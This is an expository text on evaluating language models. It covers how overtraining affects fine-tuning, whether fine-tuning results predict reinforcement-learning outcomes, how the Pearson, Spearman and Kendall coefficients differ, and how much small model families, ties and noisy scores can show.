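Longer pretraining lowers loss, but it can also make a model harder to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025). Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on science questions.

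These checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had lower rates as well as more training. Yano and colleagues' results suggest that the lower rate alone could have caused some of the damage. To rule this out, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and beyond some point the added damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

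They also analyze a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Suppose noise with variance γ² then changes every parameter. Learning one more feature, of strength σ, changes the noisy network's loss by at least:

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

where d is the width of the network. Each new feature makes the network fit the data better but also gives the noise something more to damage. The later features are weak, so σ eventually falls below 2dγ², and from then on more pretraining raises the loss after noise. A lower fine-tuning rate disturbs the parameters less and can delay this, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

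Larger models seem to tolerate more pretraining. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers an estimate of when it might begin. In its experiments, larger models could learn more tasks before their ability to learn declined. The number of tasks grew with parameter count to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size let it learn about 1.8 times as many. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters puts the start of the decline at about 9 trillion tokens. That is a long extrapolation, but real training runs do use that many tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion.

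### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning, reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning. On math problems, the model tries each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, examined whether the best model after fine-tuning is also the best after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3-4B, varying the amount of data and the number of passes over it. They then applied reinforcement learning to each version and averaged scores over seven math benchmarks.

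High scores after fine-tuning were often a poor guide to final results. Mistral's fine-tuning score kept rising for up to four passes over the data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two passes. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3's score a lot, yet more fine-tuning led to worse final results. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly at first but left less room for later improvement.

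In both O'Neill and colleagues' and Kang and colleagues' experiments, repeated passes over the training data eventually raised validation loss without lowering task scores. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the models with raised validation loss then gained less from reinforcement learning, so validation loss was an early sign of a problem that the task scores did not show.

Their other predictor is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is:

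Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%, while the ordinary score, Pass@1, is 25%. Reinforcement learning of this kind can improve a model on a problem only if some attempts succeed, so a model that succeeds occasionally has more to gain than one that always fails.

The next table gives Spearman ρ between the final scores and the scores predicted from each measurement, for models trained on different amounts of the same data.

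| Measurement after fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Validation loss also improved predictions of the scores themselves. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half the models and used it to predict the scores of the other half. R² rose from 0.57 with Pass@1 to 0.88 with validation loss for Llama, and from 0.50 to 0.79 for Mistral.

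Kang and colleagues could not use validation loss to compare models fine-tuned on different datasets, because each dataset had its own validation examples. Pass@64 still correlated strongly with final scores, with ρ of 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, but it requires generating at least 64 answers to every problem, which loses much of the computational savings of using loss. They left Qwen3 out of these correlations because its final scores were too similar to one another. The figures therefore come from two models, both tested only on mathematics.

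## How do the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients differ?

Pearson r depends on how far apart the models' losses and scores are, while Spearman ρ and Kendall τ depend only on their order. The three can therefore differ widely on the same models. One strong model can raise r even when the others show no relationship between loss and score, and tiny differences between models that all score near chance can change ρ and τ a lot.

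### The formulas

Suppose a researcher has n models, each with a loss and a task score. Let x be the loss with its sign reversed, so that higher is better on both measures, and let y be the score. With x̄ and ȳ as the averages, Pearson r is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Each model adds one product to the top of the fraction. The product is positive if the model is above average on both measures or below average on both, and it is largest for models far from both averages. The bottom of the fraction keeps r between −1 and 1, and r equals 1 only if all the points lie on a rising straight line.

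Spearman ρ is the same calculation on ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's rank by loss and its rank by score. Spearman's ρ equals 1 whenever the two orders match, even if the relationship is curved.

Kendall τ compares the models two at a time. C is the number of pairs that loss and score put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders:

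τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, whereas Spearman's ρ gives extra weight to models whose two ranks are far apart, because it squares the rank differences. For example, suppose five models are ranked by loss and the three with the highest losses come out in reverse order on the task. Three of the ten pairs are then wrong, so τ is 0.4 and ρ is 0.6. If instead the model with the highest loss outperforms the three with the next-highest losses, three pairs are still wrong and τ is still 0.4, but ρ falls to 0.4 because that model is three places from where its loss would put it.

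### A worked example

The five models below are invented. The task is a four-option multiple-choice test, so guessing scores about 25%. Rank 1 is the worst. The last column shows the product that each model adds to the numerator of r.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Accuracy | Rank by loss | Rank by accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 25.1% | 1 | 3 | 2.99 |
| B | 3.0 | 24.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.63 |
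| C | 2.8 | 25.3% | 3 | 4 | 0.14 |
| D | 2.6 | 24.9% | 4 | 2 | −1.32 |
| E | 2.3 | 61.0% | 5 | 5 | 13.81 |

The products add up to 17.26. The squared distances from the average add up to 0.488 for loss and 1,035.5 for accuracy, so r = 17.26 / √(0.488 × 1,035.5) = 0.77. The squared rank differences are 4, 1, 1, 4 and 0, which gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 10)/(5 × 24) = 0.5. Loss and accuracy agree on seven of the ten pairs and disagree on A–B, A–D and C–D, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

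Model E supplies 80% of the total for r. Without it, r would be −0.06, and ρ and τ would both be 0. r also shows very little about how good E is. If E had scored 30% instead of 61%, r would still be 0.76. It mostly reflects that the one model that can do the task also has the lowest loss.

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ can change a lot when models with nearly equal scores swap ranks. Models A to D all score near 25%, where the standard error on a 1,000-question test is about 1.4 percentage points, so their order is noise. If a second test gave those four models the same scores in a different order, ρ could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and τ anywhere from −0.2 to 1, while r would stay between 0.76 and 0.78.

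### Loss or perplexity?

Replacing loss with perplexity keeps the models in the same order, so ρ and τ don't change, but r falls from 0.77 to 0.68 in the worked example. Taking the exponential stretches the gaps between high losses more than the gaps between low ones. A and B are 0.2 nats apart and D and E are 0.3 nats apart, but in perplexity A and B differ by 4.4 and D and E by only 3.5. E therefore stands out less from the other models.

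Converting losses from nats to bits doesn't change Pearson's r, because it multiplies every loss by the same number. Neither does converting to bits per byte, if all the models share a tokenizer and a validation text. But r is harder to compare between two studies if one used loss and the other used perplexity.

### From τ to decision accuracy

Decision accuracy is C divided by the total number of pairs, P. If there are no ties, every pair that isn't in the same order must be in the opposite one, so D = P − C. Substituting this into the formula for τ gives:

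τ = (C − (P − C)) / P = 2C/P − 1

Decision accuracy is therefore (τ + 1)/2, so τ = 0.4 in the worked example corresponds to a decision accuracy of 70%. Heineman and colleagues, who give this derivation, report decision accuracy partly because it is easier to interpret. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) instead uses the share of pairs in the wrong order, (1 − τ)/2, which is 30% in the example.

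A τ of 0.4 may sound worse than an r of 0.5, but it can describe a closer relationship. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, give formulas that convert one coefficient to another when both measures follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the sample is very large:

ρ = (6/π) · arcsin(r/2)

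τ = (2/π) · arcsin(r)

The next table applies these formulas to four values of r.

| r | ρ | τ | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% |

r and ρ are almost equal, but τ is much lower, even though all three describe the same relationship.

Real benchmark scores show a similar gap. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, measured how well dozens of benchmarks agree about which models are better. For the same pairs of benchmarks and the same models, they found that r was about 0.2 higher than τ. Their fitted line was r = 0.86τ + 0.21, so the gap was wider when agreement was weak (0.18 at τ = 0.2) than when it was strong (0.10 at τ = 0.8). Under a normal distribution, the gap would be widest at an r of about 0.77, so the formulas above account for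 only part of the gap they found.

Researchers often call agreement high if the coefficient passes a threshold, and Perlitz and colleagues cite earlier work that used 0.8 for both score and rank correlations. On their fitted line, an r of 0.8 corresponds to a τ of only 0.69, so the same two benchmarks could pass the threshold on r and fail it on τ. They compared benchmarks with each other, not with loss, but the same caution applies to loss because the difference comes largely from the coefficients.

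### Outliers

In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) used two invented methods of scoring machine translations to show how the coefficients differ when automatic scores are checked against human ratings. One method was noisy but followed a roughly straight line, and the other put every translation in the right order but along a curve. r was much higher for the noisy method, and τ was much higher for the curved one. ρ was closer to r on the first and to τ on the second. A single extreme point can also bring r close to 1. When they added one point at (100, 100), far from all the others, to the noisy method's data, r rose to 0.99, while τ was only 0.82.

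The farther a point lies from the others, the more it can affect Pearson's r. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients use only the order of the values, so the highest value ranks one place above the next highest however large the gap between them.

A single outlier can shift Pearson's r even in a large sample. De Winter and colleagues drew 200 points with an r of 0.231 and a Spearman's ρ of 0.222, then tried adding one more point at each position up to five standard deviations from the average on either measure. Depending on where they put it, r ranged from 0.100 to 0.312, and ρ from 0.204 to 0.233.

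Ranks offer less protection against a single faulty score when there are only a few models. Suppose loss and accuracy put five models in the same order, but a bug in the test then gives the best model the lowest accuracy. ρ falls from 1 to 0 and τ from 1 to 0.2.

An outlier in a model family may be a valid result. It is often the largest model, which may be the one people care about most. Dropping it because it distorts r would remove the only evidence that lower loss eventually brings better scores. A researcher can instead report the coefficient with and without that model. In the worked example, r is 0.77 with model E and −0.06 without it, which shows that the result depends on one model.

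### Ties

Two models tie if they have the same score or the same loss. There are several versions of τ, which differ in how they treat ties. τ-a keeps the formula above and divides by all the pairs, so it can't reach 1 if any pair is tied. τ-b adjusts for ties:

τ-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y)]

T_x is the number of pairs tied only in loss, and T_y is the number tied only in score. τ-b excludes pairs tied in both. Without ties, τ-a and τ-b are equal.

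Exact ties are rare in loss and uncommon in accuracy on a long test, but a researcher can reasonably treat slightly different accuracies as tied when the test could not reliably detect the difference. For two models scoring about 25% on 1,000 questions, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points if their errors are independent, so a gap of less than about 4 points is weak evidence that one model is better. If several models are indistinguishable from guessing, a researcher can give them all the score expected from guessing. On a test with 100,000 questions, the 0.5-point gap between B and C would probably be real, so treating it as a tie would discard information. Researchers should choose a rule for ties before they calculate the correlation, because otherwise they could pick the rule that gives the result they want.

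If A to D all count as 25%, the six pairs among them are tied in score, and loss correctly orders the other four pairs, which all include E. τ-a is 4/10 = 0.4, the same as before, because three of the six noisy pairs happened to be right and three wrong, so they cancelled out. τ-b rises to 4/√(4 × 10) = 0.63. For ρ, tied models usually get the average of the ranks they share, which is 2.5 here, and ρ becomes 0.71. (The simplified formula for ρ assumes no ties and would wrongly give 0.75.) Since the same data can give 0.4, 0.63 or 0.71, a paper that reports "Kendall's τ" should specify which version it used.

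Ties also change the relation between τ and decision accuracy. If T of the P pairs are tied in any way, the share of all pairs ordered correctly by loss is (τ-a + 1 − T/P)/2, which is 40% here. This understates how useful loss is for choosing between these models, since the order by loss was correct for every pair that could be distinguished on the test. Reporting "four out of four distinguishable pairs" is more informative and also shows how little evidence there is.

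In machine translation, ties are often informative because many translations contain no errors. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic method scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which matches every tie and gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which misses all six ties. τ-b is almost the same for both methods (0.78 and 0.77), and τ-a is higher for the second (0.47 and 0.60). They therefore propose counting a correctly predicted tie as a success, so that the first method gets 93% of pairs right and the second gets 60%.

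That measure would unfairly penalize loss, which almost never predicts a tie. They saw the same problem with translation methods that give finely graded scores, and they solved it with a procedure that automatically introduces ties into those scores to get the best agreement. Applied to loss, the procedure would treat models with nearly equal losses as tied.

If every model gets the same score, r, ρ and τ-b are all undefined because their denominators are zero. Leaving out undefined correlations can distort an average over many tasks. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one method's scores into a few broad groups, its average τ-b rose by a large margin because the correlations for difficult cases became undefined and dropped out of the average. Something similar could happen in a study of loss if small models all score zero on the hardest tasks and the researchers average only the correlations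 they can calculate.

### Curved relationships

Van den Heuvel and Zhan (2022), in *Myths About Linear and Monotonic Associations*, argue against the usual advice to use r for straight-line relationships and ranks for curved ones. They give examples of curved, steadily rising relationships in which r detects an association better than ρ or τ, and of straight-line relationships in which ρ and τ detect it better. Yasenov (2025) writes in *The Secret Life of Correlation* that the best coefficient depends on how the data are distributed, including whether the scatter is the same everywhere.

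These counterexamples are about detecting whether any relationship exists. They don't change what the coefficients measure, so there is still good reason to use τ to measure how often the model with lower loss is the better of two. But they show that a curved relationship is not enough reason to rule out r.

Van den Heuvel and Zhan also propose new definitions, under which the usual advice holds up better. In Yasenov's summary, a relationship counts as linear if known order-preserving transformations, such as taking a logarithm, would make it straight, and as monotonic if such transformations exist but may be unknown. This distinction is useful for loss. In Gadre and colleagues' formula, average error is a straight-line function of P^(−γ), where P is perplexity and γ is a fitted constant. A researcher who already knows γ can calculate r between error and P^(−γ) to see how well the formula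 fits. The researcher has to fix the transformation in advance, because whenever perplexity and error rank the models in the same order, some transformation makes r exactly 1.

De Winter and colleagues simulated how much r and ρ vary from sample to sample, drawing 100,000 samples at each of 25 sample sizes from 5 to 1,000. When both variables were normally distributed and strongly correlated (r = 0.8), the standard deviation of ρ was up to 18% higher than that of r. When the variables had many extreme values and a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation of r was higher than that of ρ, by 13.5% at a sample size of 18 and by 27% at 1,000.

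De Winter and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data. In a survey of 9,077 drivers, most people said they never made a given mistake and a few said they often did. When the researchers drew samples of 200 drivers, the sample ρ was on average closer than the sample r to the full survey's r. They recommend r when extreme values are unlikely and ρ otherwise.

The advice to prefer ρ for data like the drivers' answers should be applied carefully to scores from a model family. These scores can look similar, with most models near chance and one far above it. But in the worked example, ρ limits the influence of model E and so gives more influence to four models whose order is noise.

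*Adjust Pearson's r to Measure Arbitrary Monotone Dependence* (Ai, 2024) argues that r responds to curved relationships but understates them, and proposes a correction. The new coefficient keeps r's numerator but divides it by the largest value the numerator could have if the same numbers were paired differently. Like ρ, it equals 1 for any perfectly ordered set, but it still uses the sizes of the differences. For the five models it is 17.26/17.44, or 0.99, because reordering the four that score near chance barely changes the numerator. Ai acknowledges that the new coefficient, like r, is sensitive to outliers.

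None of these coefficients is much use if the curve changes direction, as it did on some of the tasks Lourie and colleagues examined. If five models with evenly spaced losses score 40%, 30%, 25%, 30% and 40%, then r, ρ and τ are all 0, even though a plot would show a clear curve.

### Which coefficient for which claim?

Kendall's τ is the natural choice for testing the claim that loss ranks models correctly, because it converts directly to the share of pairs in the right order. Spearman's ρ is better if putting one model far from its true place would be worse than several swaps between neighbors. Neither coefficient measures how far apart the wrongly ordered models are in accuracy, so it helps to report those gaps too.

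Pearson's r is suitable for testing the claim that one curve maps loss to score only if the expected curve is a straight line or the researcher has transformed the data to make it one. Even then, the errors in percentage points are more informative. The best straight line through the five models predicts 17% for A, which is worse than guessing. It predicts 39% for D, which scored 24.9%, and 49% for E, which scored 61%. The r of 0.77 does not show how large these errors are.

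None of the three coefficients is suitable for supporting the claim that a curve extrapolates to larger models. The measure to report is the curve's prediction error for a larger model left out of the fit.

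## How much can a correlation across a few model sizes show?

With three or four model sizes, even a perfect match between the rankings by loss and by task score could easily be chance. A perfect match across five is fairly good evidence that loss and scores are related, but how strongly is still very uncertain. Noise in the scores adds to the uncertainty because it can reverse the order of models that loss ranks correctly.

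### Counting the orderings

If loss is unrelated to performance on a task, the task scores of n models are equally likely to fall in any of n! possible orders (n! is 1 × 2 × … × n). Three models have six possible orders. One matches the ranking by loss, two have one pair reversed, two have two pairs reversed, and one has all three pairs reversed.

A perfect ranking of three models therefore has a 1 in 6 chance of occurring by luck. A two-sided test also counts the completely reversed order, which is equally extreme, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. This is the probability of a result at least this extreme if loss and scores were unrelated. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For n models, a perfect ranking has a p-value of 2/n!, which is 0.083 for four models and 0.017 for five.

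Imperfect rankings require a count of the orders with each number of wrong pairs. Michigan State University's *MTH 481 Inversions*, a set of course notes, proves a formula that builds up the count one model at a time. Take any order of n − 1 models by score and insert a new model that has the lowest loss of all. If it lands at the top, it adds no wrong pairs, and each place further down adds one more, up to n − 1. If Iₙ(k) is the number of orders of n models with exactly k wrong pairs, then:

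Iₙ(k) = Iₙ₋₁(k) + Iₙ₋₁(k − 1) + … + Iₙ₋₁(k − n + 1)

For example, four models have 1 order with no wrong pairs, 3 with one and 5 with two, so five models have 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 orders with two wrong pairs. The next table gives every possible value of τ for three, four and five models without ties, with the number of orders that produce it in parentheses.

| Wrong pairs | τ, three models | τ, four models | τ, five models |
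|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 1 | 0.33 (2) | 0.67 (3) | 0.8 (4) |
| 2 | −0.33 (2) | 0.33 (5) | 0.6 (9) |
| 3 | −1 (1) | 0 (6) | 0.4 (15) |
| 4 | | −0.33 (5) | 0.2 (20) |
| 5 | | −0.67 (3) | 0 (22) |
| 6 | | −1 (1) | −0.2 (20) |
| 7 | | | −0.4 (15) |
| 8 | | | −0.6 (9) |
| 9 | | | −0.8 (4) |
| 10 | | | −1 (1) |

If five models are in the right order except for one swapped pair of neighbors, τ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.9. Even with correlations this high, the exact two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083, because 5 of the 120 possible orders are at least this close to the right order and another 5 are at least this close to its reverse.

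The next table extends this to ten models. The last column gives the largest number of wrong pairs that still leaves p below 0.05, and the corresponding τ.

| Models | Pairs | p, perfect ranking | τ, one swap | ρ, one swap | p, one swap | Most wrong pairs for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | impossible |
| 4 | 6 | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 | impossible |
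| 5 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.083 | 0 (τ = 1) |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0028 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.017 | 1 (τ = 0.87) |
| 7 | 21 | 0.0004 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.0028 | 3 (τ = 0.71) |
| 8 | 28 | 0.00005 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 5 (τ = 0.64) |
| 9 | 36 | 0.000006 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.00005 | 8 (τ = 0.56) |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0000006 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.000006 | 11 (τ = 0.51) |

One wrong pair in a ranking of n models weakens the evidence as much as removing a model, because the p-value is the same as for a perfect ranking of n − 1. The number of wrong pairs allowed at the 5% threshold grows quickly as models are added. Five models must be in perfect order, while eight can have up to five wrong pairs.

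Even with ten models, the possible p-values are far apart. StatsDirect's *Kendall's Tau Distribution*, a help page for a statistics program, gives an example in which 11 of 45 pairs are in the wrong order. Of the 3,628,800 possible orders, 84,592 have 11 or fewer wrong pairs, so the two-sided p is 0.047. One more wrong pair would raise it to 0.073.

### Choosing the test

A researcher who predicted in advance that lower loss would bring higher scores could use a one-sided test, which halves these p-values. The p-value is then 0.042 for five models with one swap in the ranking, or for four models ranked perfectly. With three models, even a perfect ranking gives 0.17, which is too high to be significant. But Lourie and colleagues found that scores on some tasks get worse as loss falls, and a researcher who would report such a result as a finding should use the two-sided test.

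Whether a correlation is statistically significant can also depend on the choice of coefficient. Suppose six models are in the right order except for two separate swaps of neighbors. Then ρ is 0.886, which is exactly the 5% threshold for six models in saskoer.ca's *Rank Correlation Coefficient Critical Values Table* (2020), and its exact p-value is 0.033. But τ is 0.73, and its exact p-value is 0.056. The tests differ because τ is the same for every order with two wrong pairs, whereas ρ is lower for those in which one model is two places out. Both tests are valid, but a researcher who calculates both and reports only the smaller p-value overstates the evidence.

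Software often uses approximations that fail with so few models. A common one for τ treats it as normally distributed, with variance:

σ² = (4n + 10) / (9n(n − 1))

For four models, σ is 0.49, so a perfect ranking lies 2.04 standard deviations from zero. That gives a p-value of 0.042, half the true value of 0.083. Laurencelle (2022), in *Le tau de Kendall et deux variantes*, finds that the normal approximation is somewhat inaccurate up to about 100 observations, especially for extreme values. Correcting for the gaps between possible values of τ brings the p-value for the four models to 0.090. The usual approximation for ρ is no better. It gives 0.037 for one swap among five models, when the exact value is 0.083, and it gives zero for any perfect ranking, even of three models. With ten or fewer models, there is no reason to use either approximation, because a computer can quickly count the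 possible orders.

A small p-value is evidence only against the hypothesis that loss and scores are unrelated. Few people would have expected them to be unrelated in a model family whose sizes span a factor of 20. It is more useful to know how strong the relationship is.

### How strong is the relationship?

The usual way to put a range around Pearson r is Fisher's interval. The possible values of r bunch up near 1 and −1, so the method first stretches the scale:

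z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the new scale, the estimate has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), so a 95% interval runs from z − 1.96/√(n − 3) to z + 1.96/√(n − 3). The formula r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) converts both ends back to correlations.

In their study of clinical notes, O'Neill and Kirkby fitted a separate line to five model sizes for each of three dataset sizes. The lowest of the three R² values was 0.904, which gives a correlation of magnitude 0.951 and a z of 1.84. With five points, the standard error of z is 1/√2 = 0.71, and the interval for z runs from 0.45 to 3.23. This corresponds to a correlation of magnitude 0.43 to 0.997. At the lower end, loss would account for only 18% of the variation in pass rates.

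| Data | Points | Size of r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,293 examples | 5 | 0.951 | 0.43 to 0.997 |
| 2,586 examples | 5 | 0.964 | 0.55 to 0.998 |
| 4,673 examples | 5 | 0.989 | 0.84 to 0.999 |
| All runs | 15 | 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.95 |

The correlations are negative, so the interval for all 15 runs is −0.95 to −0.62. The intervals for the three individual dataset sizes overlap heavily, so the rise in R² from 0.904 to 0.978 is no evidence that the relationship gets tighter with more data.

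With four models, the standard error is 1, and an r of 0.95 has an interval from −0.13 to 0.999. With three, the formula divides by zero, so it gives no interval. If two unrelated measures follow normal distributions, r across four models is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and r across three is more likely to be near −1 or 1 than near 0. The average R² between unrelated measures across n models is 1/(n − 1), which is 50% for three models, 33% for four and 25% for five.

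These intervals depend on assumptions that a model family rarely meets. Fisher's method treats the models as a random sample from a larger population, but developers choose the sizes. If they had chosen a wider range, r would probably have been higher. The method also assumes that losses and scores jointly follow a normal distribution, which implies a straight-line relationship with no outliers. If most models score near chance and one does much better, the interval has little meaning.

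Most importantly, the points have to be independent. O'Neill and Kirkby's 15 runs were not, since they used only five base models and three training sets. In the most pessimistic case, the three runs of each base model carried no more information than one, so there were effectively five points, and the interval for an r of −0.86 would run from −0.99 to +0.09. The runs used different amounts of data, so the right interval is presumably somewhere between this one and the interval for 15 independent points, but the published correlation isn't enough to calculate it.

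### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without assuming a normal distribution. A researcher draws a new sample from the original models, with replacement, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the correlation. The researcher repeats both steps thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

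With thousands of observations, the original sample resembles the population it came from, and the method usually works well. Five models are too few for that resemblance to be reliable. A new sample contains on average only 3.4 different models, and only about 4% of samples contain all five. About 10% contain just two, for which r is exactly 1 or −1, since a straight line passes through any two points. Only 126 combinations are possible, however many samples are drawn.

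The bootstrap interval is most misleading when the ranking is perfect. If loss orders all five models correctly, it also orders every subset correctly, so ρ and τ-b equal 1 in every resample for which they can be calculated. The interval then runs from 1 to 1, which looks like complete certainty, but resampling only reuses the same five models and can't show whether a sixth would fit the ranking. A perfect ranking of three models would produce the same interval, even though its p-value is 0.33.

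Resampling the test questions is much more useful, because there are usually hundreds or thousands of them. It shows how much the order of these five models might change on a different set of similar questions, but not how other models would behave.

### Noise in the scores

So far, the scores themselves have been exact. In practice, a model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Suppose two models would get 60% and 62% of all possible questions of some kind right, and a researcher tests both on 200 questions. If their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of:

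√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.62 × 0.38/200) = 0.049

The true gap of 2 points is 0.41 standard errors, so the better model gets the lower score about a third of the time. With 1,000 questions, this would happen about 18% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,200 questions.

When two models answer the same questions, their errors are usually correlated because some questions are hard for both. This correlation makes the comparison more reliable. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, a 200-question test would rank them in the wrong order about 28% of the time.

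Such reversals lower τ even if loss ranks the models perfectly. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of methods for learning from data tables, derives by how much. The result is about methods scored on many tables, but it applies equally to models scored on many questions. If Δ is the true difference between two models, N is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation of a single result, the chance of getting the pair in the right order is:

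P(right order) = Φ(Δ · √N / (σ · √2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Each pair contributes 2P − 1 to τ on average, so the expected τ is the average of 2P − 1 over all pairs.

Suppose five models have true accuracies of 56%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 64%, and the models with lower loss always have higher true accuracy. A model's score on a single question (1 if correct, 0 if not) has a standard deviation of about 0.49.

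| Gap | Pairs | Right order, 200 questions | Right order, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 66% | 90% |
| 4 points | 3 | 79% | 99.5% |
| 6 points | 2 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 8 points | 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Expected τ | | 0.55 | 0.92 |

In this example loss ranks the models perfectly, but a researcher who used 200 questions would on average find a τ of 0.55 and might conclude that loss is a mediocre guide. If the true accuracies were 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the expected τ on 200 questions would be about 0.98.

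Rankings from two noisy tests agree with each other less than either agrees with the true ranking. When the formula from *STRABLE* is used to compare two tests, each pair contributes (2P − 1)² instead of 2P − 1. For the five closely matched models, the expected τ between two separate 200-question tests would be 0.35. On the *STRABLE* benchmark of 445 methods, rankings from two separate sets of 54 tables had a τ of about 0.86, while the estimated agreement between one such ranking and the true one was 0.90.

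Researchers can check how much noise is in their scores by splitting the questions into two random halves, ranking the models on each half and calculating τ between the two rankings. If the rankings differ, the ranking by loss can't be expected to match either of them closely. The maximum τ that can be expected between loss and the full-test scores is higher than the τ between the halves, because only the scores are noisy and the full test has twice as many questions as each half.

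*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar baseline to check whether different questions about the same skill rank eight models alike. The baseline is the average τ, over 50 draws, between the ranking from a small random subset of an established test and the ranking from the full test. Only a τ clearly below this baseline counts as evidence that the other questions measure something different. The same baseline would suit a study of loss, though it is slightly inflated because each subset is part of the test it is compared with.

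Experiments with real benchmarks confirm that closely matched models are hard to rank. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) used the published results of several hundred models to test how often a small set of questions puts two models in the same order as the full benchmark. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, no method of choosing ten questions got the order right more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions chosen at random, the order was right more than 90% of the time. The formula for independent errors would predict only about 75% for 500 questions, so the models presumably tended to fail on the same questions.

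Yauney and colleagues also looked at instruction-tuned models that all had 8 billion parameters. Of the pairs of models, 51% were too close for a test of 25 MMLU-Pro questions to order them correctly at least 80% of the time. They point out that a single τ does not show this. A τ of 0.74 over nearly 100 models could mean that a test orders very different models almost perfectly and similar ones little better than chance.

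Adding test questions can't remove the noise that comes from training. In the experiments by Magnusson and colleagues, retraining a model with a different random seed changed its accuracy with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a single model of a size that averages 2 points higher would still score below a single model of the other size about 24% of the time, even on an unlimited number of questions. This noise matters for claims about model sizes in general, but not for choosing between two finished models, because that choice depends only on those models' own scores.

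### What happens with real subsets of models

Perlitz and colleagues measured how much τ depends on the choice of models. For pairs of benchmarks with published scores for many models, they repeatedly drew a random subset of the models and calculated τ between the two benchmarks on that subset. With the smallest subsets, the standard deviation of τ approached 0.25, equivalent to about 12 percentage points of decision accuracy.

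One of their benchmark pairs was Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations with follow-up questions. The τ between them ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models were included. One researcher could therefore have reported that the benchmarks are almost interchangeable, and another that they rank about one in six pairs of models in opposite orders.

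They then drew sets of models that were next to each other in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh. Agreement was lower for these neighbors than for random sets of the same size, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks. The formula for noisy scores predicts lower agreement among neighbors because their true scores are closer together. However, two benchmarks can also disagree because they measure different abilities.

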